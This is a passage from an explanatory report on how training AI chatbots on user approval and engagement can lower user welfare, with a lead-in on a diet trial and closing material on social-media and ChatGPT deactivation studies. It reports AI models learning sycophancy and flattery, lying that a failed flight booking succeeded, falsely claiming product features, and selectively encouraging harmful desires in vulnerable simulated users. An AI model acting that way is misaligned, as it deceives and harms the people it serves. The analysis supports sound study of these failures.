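The trial also provides better evidence for the relative claim than for an absolute one. Participants ate both diets in random order, but no group kept eating their usual food, so some of the weight loss on both diets may have come from joining a trial and receiving free, planned meals. To test whether a healthy ultra-processed diet is good for people in absolute terms, researchers would need to randomise some participants to their usual food.

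Even the relative result has weak points. Ten people withdrew on the minimally processed diet and none on the ultra-processed one. If the minimally processed diet was working least well for those ten, their absence would make it look better than it is, as with the tea drinkers who quit the home test. The order of the diets also mattered. The diets differed by 1.86 points in the first period but, according to Rutigliani and colleagues, did not differ in the second. People may have been tiring of the regime. Those who ate the minimally processed diet first reported sticking to it 92% of the time, compared with 79% for those who ate it second.

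Among the other outcomes, triglycerides (fats in the blood) improved more on the minimally processed diet, but LDL cholesterol, a risk factor for heart disease, fell more on the ultra-processed one. Louie complains that commentators have ignored results that favour the ultra-processed diet. O'Neill's article is an example, because it wrongly credits the minimally processed diet with the better LDL result.

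Participants rated the two diets about equally overall, but they gave the minimally processed diet lower marks for flavour, delivery and preparation. They also reported better control over their cravings on the minimally processed diet. A company choosing between these diets by flavour and retention would pick the ultra-processed one, and its customers would lose less weight. Louie concludes from the dropouts that a diet can't help people who abandon it, and he wants future trials to treat dropout as a primary outcome. That seems right for anyone deciding what to recommend, but it is a reason to report retention alongside health, not instead of it.

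### Confounder or mediator?

Researchers broadly agree that people eat more when food is soft and calorie-dense, but disagree about whether this supports or weakens the claim that ultra-processing causes overeating.

A confounder accompanies a supposed cause and affects the outcome on its own, while a mediator is a step by which the cause produces the outcome. If the NIH's ultra-processed menu happened to consist of soft, dense foods, then softness and density are confounders, and researchers should adjust for them before blaming processing. If processing makes the food soft and dense, these features are mediators, and adjusting for them would remove the effect the researchers are trying to measure, a mistake statisticians call overadjustment.

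Forde and colleagues take the first view and describe eating speed as a possible confounder in the 2019 trial. Their best evidence is that calorie intake per minute varies widely within each class of food. Forde, Mars and de Graaf compared 327 foods and found that people took in an average of 36 kcal a minute from unprocessed foods and 69 from ultra-processed ones. But the unprocessed foods ranged from 2 kcal a minute for lettuce to more than 230 for orange juice and whole milk. With so much variation within each class, the label is a poor guide to how fast people will take in calories from a particular food.

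*What if we've got ultra-processed foods wrong?* (Ball, 2026) describes a reanalysis of the existing trials in which Danish, Dutch and British researchers reach a similar conclusion. They add that people may have eaten less of the unprocessed diets because the food was unfamiliar. This explanation does not fit the 2019 trial very well, since its participants rated both menus about equally familiar.

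Dicken, who led the UPDATE trial, takes the second view. He argues that ultra-processed foods tend to be soft and energy-dense because companies tune their products to sell, so a trial that equalised texture and energy density would compare foods unlike those in the shops. He accepts that such trials can show how much each mechanism contributes, and he rejects the idea that ultra-processed foods are intrinsically unhealthy.

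In the interim NIH results, the size of the effect depends heavily on this choice. Intake differed by about 1,000 kcal a day between the minimally processed diet and the ultra-processed diet that was high in both energy density and hyper-palatability. With those two features held constant, the difference was about 170 kcal a day, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The first figure can guide advice on whether to swap typical ready meals for home cooking, but deciding whether to reformulate ready meals or ban an additive requires the second, together with the figures for each step between.

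Processing may also have effects independent of either feature. *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* (Dolan, 2026) reports a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a whole-food meal matched on a dozen nutritional measures. But a larger rise in insulin after one meal does not show that the meal did anyone lasting harm.

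If energy density and texture cause most of the overeating, companies could in principle make ultra-processed food that people don't overeat. Dicken doubts that they will do so voluntarily, because they fear customers will like the new version less and because they profit from volume. In the Wageningen trial, people liked the slow diet just as much as the fast one, which is evidence against the fear about customers. But they also ate 264 g less of it a day, which supports the concern about volume.

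## How training on user approval can lower welfare

Preference training resembles how food companies adjust recipes based on consumer tests, except that a computer makes the adjustments, using predictions of what people will like. Two formulas describe the core of this process, and we can use them to work out when it lowers or raises users' welfare.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers usually fit a reward model's scores, or rewards, to raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

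P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 1 point higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is 3 points higher wins 95%.

Developers then train the chat model to earn high rewards, but subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. The model is trying to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the starting model.

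The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. When β is small, the penalty is weak and the model can go a long way in pursuit of reward. This problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives in this form:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z,

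where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, relies on the same solution to train a chat model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Real training only approximates this. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the exact solution and acknowledge that real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and that real chat models have limited capacity. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training.)

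### A worked example

Suppose a user shows the model a business plan with a serious flaw. The model can give a frank answer, which points out the flaw and is worth 2 units of welfare to the user, or a flattering answer, which praises the plan and is worth nothing. Raters can partly tell what is good for them, so half of an answer's welfare counts towards its reward. They also enjoy validation, which adds 1.5 to the flattering answer's reward. These numbers are invented.

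| Answer | Welfare | Half of welfare | Validation bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Flattering | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The flattering answer scores 0.5 higher, so raters prefer it 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 62% of the time. Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.25. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.5 / 0.25) = exp(2), from 1:1 to about 7.4:1, so the trained model flatters 88% of the time. Mean welfare falls from 1.0 to 0.12 × 2 = 0.24.

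Approval rises much less sharply. Raters comparing an answer from the trained model with one from the starting model would prefer the trained model's about 55% of the time. An A/B test would show a small improvement in approval, even though users had lost three quarters of the welfare they had been getting.

The size of the loss depends on β:

| β | Share of flattering answers | Mean welfare |
|---|---|---|
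| 1 | 62% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 88% | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.01 |

At β = 1, the model flatters exactly as often as raters prefer flattery. With stronger optimization, the model flatters almost always, even when only a modest majority of raters prefer it.

### When training raises welfare instead

Training lowers welfare in this example only because the flattery bonus (1.5) is larger than half the difference in welfare (1.0). With a bonus of 0.6, the frank answer would lead by 0.4, and the same training would raise mean welfare from 1.0 to 1.66. A taste for flattery therefore makes training harmful only if it outweighs what raters can perceive of their own interests.

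The drop in welfare also depends on the bonus going to the worse answer. If validating answers were as likely to be helpful as any others, training would make validation more common but still raise welfare. Similarly, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, under fairly mild conditions, random reward model errors that are independent of an answer's true quality make training less efficient but don't reverse its effect.

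Shapira and colleagues give a general rule that training raises the average of any trait exactly when that trait has a positive covariance with exp(reward / β) across the starting model's answers to a prompt. They apply the rule to sycophancy, but it also holds for welfare. The exponential gives the highest rewards so much weight that, under strong optimization, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can outweigh frank answers that score better on average.

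The result also depends on how often the starting model flatters. If it did so only 5% of the time, the training in the example would raise the rate to 28%, not 88%. If it never flattered, the formula would give a rate of zero after training too.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that there are only two answers. Suppose the model can also give a warm, frank answer that praises the user's effort while pointing out the flaw. This answer has a welfare of 2 and a validation bonus of 1, for a reward of 2. If the starting model gives each of the three answers a third of the time, the trained model chooses the warm, frank one 87% of the time, and mean welfare rises from 1.33 to 1.77. Raters value validation as much as before, but the model can now provide it without misleading anyone. How often preference training does harm therefore depends partly on how often such an answer exists and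 whether the starting model ever produces it.

### Do raters reward sycophancy?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used real preference data to test whether raters favour answers that validate the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had used to train its models, had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

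A six-point edge in comparisons can produce a much larger shift in a model's behavior. By the Bradley–Terry formula, winning 56% of comparisons corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.24. At β = 0.25, that lead would raise the model's rate of flattery from 50% to 72%, other things being equal.

Other things are often not equal, because agreeing with a mistaken user makes an answer less truthful. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic chat model, scored a persuasive endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, though it still favored the endorsement for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. These endorsements were unusually persuasive, because the researchers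 had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The improvement from adding an explanation suggests that the third answer in the worked example is often available.

Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest reward, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Some kinds became more common during Claude 2's actual training, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage began.

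Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They took factual questions to which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. The same reward model can therefore increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others, and the overall effect depends on the mix of questions.

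They also conjecture that people reward agreement more when judging answers to what they wrote themselves, since they often believe any mistakes their messages contain. Nobody seems to have tested this. If true, it matters a good deal for products, because a thumbs-up normally comes from the person who wrote the message.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.5 would make the two rewards equal, so the model would still flatter half the time, as it did at the start. The hard part is reliably detecting unwarranted agreement, especially when the user only implies a belief. A strongly optimized model may also learn to exploit the detector's errors.

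### Which stage of training adds sycophancy?

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested whether models become sycophantic only when developers begin training on preferences, as they would if approval were the only cause. They examined 13 versions of openly available models, covering successive stages of training in five families, and found two behaviours with different origins.

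In the first, the user suggests a wrong answer along with the question. This moved every model towards the wrong answer, including base models. A professor's suggestion moved base models more than one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Base models have only learned to continue text, so this deference can't come from raters' approval.

In the second, the model answers correctly and the user objects, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version changed its answer more often than its base model, and the finished models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. This behaviour grew at every training stage in the OLMo 2 family, but in Tülu 3 it peaked after the model had learned to imitate example answers, and preference training then reduced it.

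Some of the disagreement in earlier research comes from how researchers count changed answers. A model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion outweighs that answer's initial lead over the alternatives, and Yao and colleagues found that later training made these leads two to twenty times larger. A finished model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model while giving the user's opinion just as much weight. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and mostly small models, so it may not apply to praise or personal advice.

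*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) finds that sycophancy does emerge at the preference stage in a newer model, OLMo 3. Training the model only to imitate the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase. All six methods that contrast preferred and rejected answers produced at least as large an increase as the original training. Yet filtering out up to 60,000 suspect training examples had little effect. A model can apparently pick up sycophancy from another model through comparisons that look neutral. If so, a rise in sycophancy after preference training does not prove that human raters rewarded flattery.

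### Over-optimizing the reward model

In the worked example, the reward model predicts raters' choices perfectly, but those choices diverge from the raters' welfare. A second problem arises when the reward model predicts their choices incorrectly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the point at which increasing the predicted reward strictly decreases the true reward. Over-optimization is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

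Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the raters and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. As they optimized against a small model, its own scores kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell. When they picked the best of n sampled answers, the gold score R followed

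R = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at d = a/b. They fitted this curve to data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, produced a slightly different curve that also rose and fell. In their experiments, a penalty for leaving the starting model did about as much good as stopping the training early.

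*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, for methods that skip the reward model.

The two problems need different remedies. A larger reward model trained on more comparisons reduces over-optimization because it predicts raters more accurately. It would not help the user with the flawed business plan, and might make things worse by predicting raters' taste for flattery more accurately too. Stopping optimization early doesn't fully solve that problem either, because in the worked example welfare falls from the first step, without the initial rise that Gao and colleagues observed.

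### Training on what users do

Paid raters are expensive, so developers have looked for signals that users produce for free. In 2023 Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with AI characters, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app sent the one with the highest predicted reward (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). The company didn't retrain the chatbot, but choosing among replies shifts its behaviour in much the same direction as retraining would.

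They also trained a reward model to predict whether the user would ask for a different reply, a sign of disapproval, and a third that combined the two signals. They gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with users who had no reward model.

| What the reward model favoured | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
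| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The replies that prolonged conversations most were not the ones that brought the most people back, so engagement is not a single target. Irvine and colleagues aimed to entertain people, and their experiment shows that selecting replies based on user behaviour can raise engagement considerably. They did not measure welfare, so it is unknown whether users were better or worse off.

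*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model learns to do when it is trained to win users' approval. The researchers took a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 and repeatedly trained it on conversations with other AI models, which played the users and rated its answers. In one setting, the model tried to book a flight, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit theft.

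The most worrying result came when the researchers made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded the model for supporting harmful desires. The model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and encouraged those desires, while giving everyone else suitable advice. An average can easily hide this harm. If 2% of users each lose 2 units of welfare and the rest lose nothing, mean welfare falls by just 0.04 units.

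Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began talking users out of booking. Mixing in safety data improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers built the susceptibility into them. They concede that one of their settings is unrealistic as a whole, but argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users would give this kind of feedback. That seems fair. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist and the model can identify them, but it doesn't show how many there are or how strongly they would reward harmful answers.

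### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a real product is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

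In terms of the worked example, the thumbs signal plausibly increased the validation bonus relative to the rest of the reward. The episode is not a clean test of this reading. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal.

In pre-release testing, the model did well on offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test liked the model, as one would expect if it was sycophantic, but OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the expert testers' doubts. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

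OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, let problems of behaviour and personality block a release even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a later document on the episode that describes a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That remedy will work only if people judge an answer more accurately later than they do at the time.

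### Does the timing of feedback cause the problem?

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this idea by training models on judgments made with hindsight. Their main setting is an online shop where a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer can't. The customer's utility is −1 if they buy something unsuitable and 0 if they buy nothing. If they buy something suitable, their utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

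An AI model played the customers and judged pairs of conversations to train two chatbots. For the first chatbot, it judged them as soon as the customer had decided. For the second, it first received a simulation of what happened next, such as the customer discovering that the television was not 8K. As the first chatbot trained, satisfaction rose and utility fell below zero, because the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Satisfaction and utility both rose as the second chatbot trained.

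The researchers then randomly assigned 200 real people to shop with one chatbot or the other. The participants rated their satisfaction before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and those who bought a product could return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
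| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The difference of 0.05 is too small to show that people liked the misleading one more, so the result doesn't quite meet the earlier definition of a gap, which requires approval or engagement to rise. But it shows that immediate ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in how well chatbots serve people.

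The experiment is good evidence that judging too early can cause misalignment, since the two chatbots differed only in what the judge knew. But it tested the effect of information, not of time passing. The simulated judge saw the outcome at once, and a real user who waits a month and learns nothing new gains no hindsight. In the worked example, hindsight would make raters more aware of their welfare. If all of an answer's welfare counted towards its reward instead of half, the frank answer would have the higher reward (2.0 to 1.5), the trained model would be frank 88% of the time, and mean welfare would rise to 1.76.

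Shopping is an easy case because the customer finds out whether the television is 8K. Someone who cuts off a friend on a chatbot's advice never sees how the friendship would have gone, and may feel just as satisfied with the advice a year later. A simulation could in principle supply that outcome, but it would have to predict the course of a friendship rather than look up a product feature in a table. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need adapting for long chains of cause and effect, and they have not tested it on personal advice.

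## When time spent with a system shows value and when it does not

A company that treats return visits as a sign of usefulness assumes that people spend time on what is good for them. Economists call this inference revealed preference. How well it holds depends on what else people could have done with the time and whether they could stop when they wanted to.

Suppose two services each keep a user for 30 items, such as videos or chatbot replies. The user's best alternative, perhaps phoning a friend, is worth 1.0 per item. One service gives 1.2 per item, so the user gains 30 × (1.2 − 1.0) = 6. The other gives 0.8, so the user loses 6, even though the two companies' logs are identical.

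It is obvious why someone would stay with the first service, but less obvious why anyone would stay for 30 items with the second.

### Two selves and one decision

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains such behaviour by splitting the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self looks ahead, and in the model its preferences are what the user really wants. But the impulsive self is faster. If an item appeals to it, the user automatically goes on to the next one. The reflective self gets to decide whether to leave only if the item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

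The model has four variables:

- **Value (v):** what an average item is worth to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **Outside option (W):** what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- **Span (q):** the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- **Moreishness (p):** the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self.

A session starts with items the user wants, 1/(1−q) of them on average, and each adds v − W to their welfare. Then come p/(1−p) unwanted items, which are worth nothing and cost W each in lost time. So on average

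session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p),

net value = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p).

The second service in the example could consist of 10 wanted items worth 2.4 each, followed by 20 unwanted items worth nothing, for an average of 24/30 = 0.8 per item. The wanted items are twice as good as the first service's items, and a user who could leave after the tenth would gain 14 instead of losing 6.

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking the unwanted items into account. The table shows what happens as a company makes this service more moreish and changes nothing else.

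| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value | Does the user come? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | +14 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | +10 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | +5 | Yes |
| 0.933 | 14 | 24 | 0 | Just |
| 0.95 | 19 | 29 if they came | −5 | No |

The company sees sessions grow from 10 items to 24, and then the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (the pull to keep consuming) varies, the level that produces the longest sessions gives the user a net value of exactly zero, so that user would be no worse off without the app.

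So someone who foresees a loss of 6 never opens the app. The second service keeps its user only if that user underestimates how long they will stay.

Muldoon and Parke blamed the incentives of companion companies. In this model, the company wants only for its users to be happy, but it still harms them because it treats long sessions as evidence of happiness.

### Salad and chips

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that whether engagement is a good guide depends on the content. They give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host can't tell whether to refill the bowl, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping someone will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl held salad, the host could safely refill it. Similarly, when a company improves the value and span of content that isn't moreish, sessions get longer and users are better off.

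Many real changes make content both more moreish and more valuable. If the value of a wanted item in the example above is 2.4 + 1.6p instead of a constant 2.4, raising p from 0 to 0.75 lengthens sessions from 10 items to 13 and increases net value from 14 to 23. Engagement is a good guide to value only up to that point. As p rises further, sessions keep getting longer while net value falls, reaching zero at nearly 40 items.

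The most engaging content can also be worse than the best content even when it is no more moreish. In that case, it has a longer span and a lower value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spread an answer over six messages would have the same effect. But if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

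The paper suggests several ways for a company to find out which kind of content it has. The company can ask people how long they meant to stay and compare this with how long they stayed. It can insert a break and see whether people leave, since those who still want more will carry on. It can also count how many people visit, because longer sessions among fewer users are a warning sign.

The model fits chatbots less well than video feeds. A feed can play the next item automatically, while a chatbot waits for the user to type, and in an extension of the model, having to choose interrupts the impulsive self. A chatbot that ends each reply with a tempting question may partly undo this effect. The model also treats opening the app as a reflective decision, which may be wrong for some chatbot users. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) described behaviour suggesting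 that how often people use a chatbot is a better sign of dependence than how long each session lasts.

### How much use is unwanted?

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated how much social media use people would rather avoid. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their screen time with an app. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

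The researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits that took effect the next day and, in most cases, could not be overridden immediately. Although nobody paid them to use the limits, 78% set ones that constrained them, which people with no self-control problem would have had no reason to do. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

A separate randomly assigned group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the next three weeks, which suggests that use is partly habit.

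A lapse in self-control that adds an hour of use today therefore makes another more likely tomorrow. When Allcott and colleagues put the two results into a model of habit, they calculated that removing self-control problems would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. Unlike the measured 22 minutes, the 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade. The participants had also volunteered for the study, during the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys had guided them through setting limits.

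A service can be good for people even if a third of their use is unwanted. In the two-selves model, with two wanted items for every unwanted one, users are still better off if the wanted items are worth more than 1.5 times the alternative. The experiment also found mixed effects on well-being. People paid to cut down reported better concentration, but their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

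No such estimate seems to exist for chatbots yet. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* could help, because its participants go through one phase in which they can bypass a block on AI and another in which they can't. Someone who welcomes the block but keeps bypassing it has the kind of conflict the model describes.

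### Paying people to leave Facebook

Limits show that people want to use a service less, but not whether they would be better off without it. To find that out, researchers have paid people to quit. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, discusses the best-known experiment, which Hunt Allcott and others published in 2020. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was $100. Among the 61% who asked for less than $102, the researchers paid a random half to deactivate and kept the other half as a control group.

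Those who left became happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed. The improvement was small, about 25–40% of what therapy typically achieves. Yet they still wanted a median payment of about $86 to stay away for another month.

Later estimates of the benefit of deactivation are smaller. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* reports two large experiments before the 2020 US election. Some people deactivated their accounts for six weeks, while the controls did so for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An effect of 0.060 would move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile. This is evidence against the idea that Facebook makes its users happier, but the effect is too small to suggest widespread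 misery.

The dollar figures are questionable too. In a national survey, Sunstein asked some Facebook users what they would pay for a month of access and others what they would accept to give it up. The medians were $5 and $99, about a twentyfold difference, whereas people usually ask only about twice as much to give something up as they would pay for it. Sunstein suspects that many of the low answers are protests against being charged for something free, and that people naming a high price aren't thinking about what else the money could buy. If so, neither figure reliably measures welfare.

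### Products that people use and wish away

Someone might also use a product they dislike because everyone else uses it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues call this a product market trap in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram in three situations. To encourage honest answers, they said students might later receive a real offer at a random price if their answers implied they would accept it.

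| What the student is pricing | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Leaving when other participants on campus are also asked to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| All participants on campus leaving, including the student | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

TikTok and Instagram are both worth a good deal to their users by the measure in the first row, but by the measure in the last row, the average user would pay to be rid of them. Users disagree a lot, with 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users putting a negative value on the app's presence on campus. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, so their answers don't fully match the prices. The method doesn't make every app look like a trap, since just 5% of students wanted a world without Maps, included for comparison.

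Students who used an app but wished it didn't exist most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. Each student may be right to stay while the others do, so this isn't a failure of self-control. In the two-selves model, the app is the better option partly because other people's use of it lowers W, the value of time spent elsewhere.

A private conversation with an AI companion probably creates little fear of missing out. A chatbot that helps with coursework might be closer to a trap if students feel they have to use it because their classmates do. Researchers could ask the same three questions about chatbots.

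### Two weeks without ChatGPT

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest chatbot equivalent of the Facebook experiments. The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

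Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). The two-week group also saw people in person more often and reported more social support. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood, broader psychological well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. These participants were not looking for company, but the chatbot may still have replaced small everyday contacts, since some said that without AI they had asked family, friends or colleagues for help.

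The time people spent with AI each day did not predict how much giving it up reduced their loneliness (p = 0.97), but the age of their account did. If this holds up, minutes per day are a poor guide to which users are worse off for using AI, even where the average effect is real.

The result warrants caution because the effect is small and rests on self-reports from people who knew which group they were in. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), though adjusting for this gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues also enrolled only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes those who value it most. The comparison was with using no AI at all, so the trial can't show whether a different version of ChatGPT would have left people less lonely.

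### The case for trusting users

People who choose Facebook over a slightly better mood may be making an informed choice. In the 2020 experiment, those who stayed on Facebook knew more about politics than those who left. Sunstein, no admirer of the platforms, grants that people might accept a little more anxiety in exchange for that knowledge or for contact with friends. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that participants who had gone without Facebook were more likely than the control group to say people would miss it. On an objective list theory of welfare, or one based on considered desires, users could be better off with Facebook even though they are less happy.

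The argument also applies to the market for AI companions. A person who feels worse after months with a companion has good reason to cancel, so the companions that last should be the ones that benefit their users. The two-selves model gives this some support, because the reflective self decides whether to come back. That ensures only that users are no worse off than with their best alternative, but competition improves the alternative. A user who gains 5 from one companion will leave it for a rival that offers 10, and the rival can offer more by being less tempting to keep using.

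Chai's experiment is consistent with this explanation, since the replies that prolonged conversations most were not the ones that brought the most people back. A company that depends on subscriptions would then have a reason to stop maximising the time users spend.

The market can protect people in this way only if they foresee the effects of their use and act on what they foresee. Participants in the study by Allcott and colleagues showed good foresight, underestimating their future use by only about 4% and correctly predicting that cutting down would be habit-forming. But they hardly acted on that prediction. People who knew they would later be paid to cut down had good reason to start breaking the habit early, but they reduced their use in advance by only about 12% as much as fully forward-looking people would have.

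Companions may pose a further problem because they could make the alternative worse. If a user spends a year of evenings with the earlier service that gives 0.8 per item and loses touch with friends, the alternative might fall in value from 1.0 to 0.5. Staying for 30 items would then be a gain of 30 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 9, and leaving would be a mistake. Yet the user would be 6 worse off each session than if they had kept their friends. In this case the companion retains people because it has harmed them, and competition between companions doesn't help much. The ChatGPT trial makes this possibility worth taking seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone's friendships suffered lasting damage.

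The most direct test would be to compare two versions of the same product. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared Facebook users who saw ads with a random subset who had seen none for years. Among 53,083 users, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they valued the service. But the researchers, several of whom work at Meta, inferred welfare from how much people would need to be paid to leave Facebook, which is the measure in dispute.

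For companions, researchers would have to assign new users to different versions at random, let them quit, and follow everyone for months, including those who quit. The market argument would be strong if the versions that kept people longest also left them with better moods and as many friends, and weak if retention were highest where friendships had shrunk. Researchers could also have people use two versions in turn and then choose one, to see whether they pick the one they did better on. The Facebook experiment suggests that such learning is slow, because after a month off Facebook that had left them happier, people lowered the price they asked for another month off by only about 14%.

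## Sycophantic advice: experiments on what users like and what it does to them

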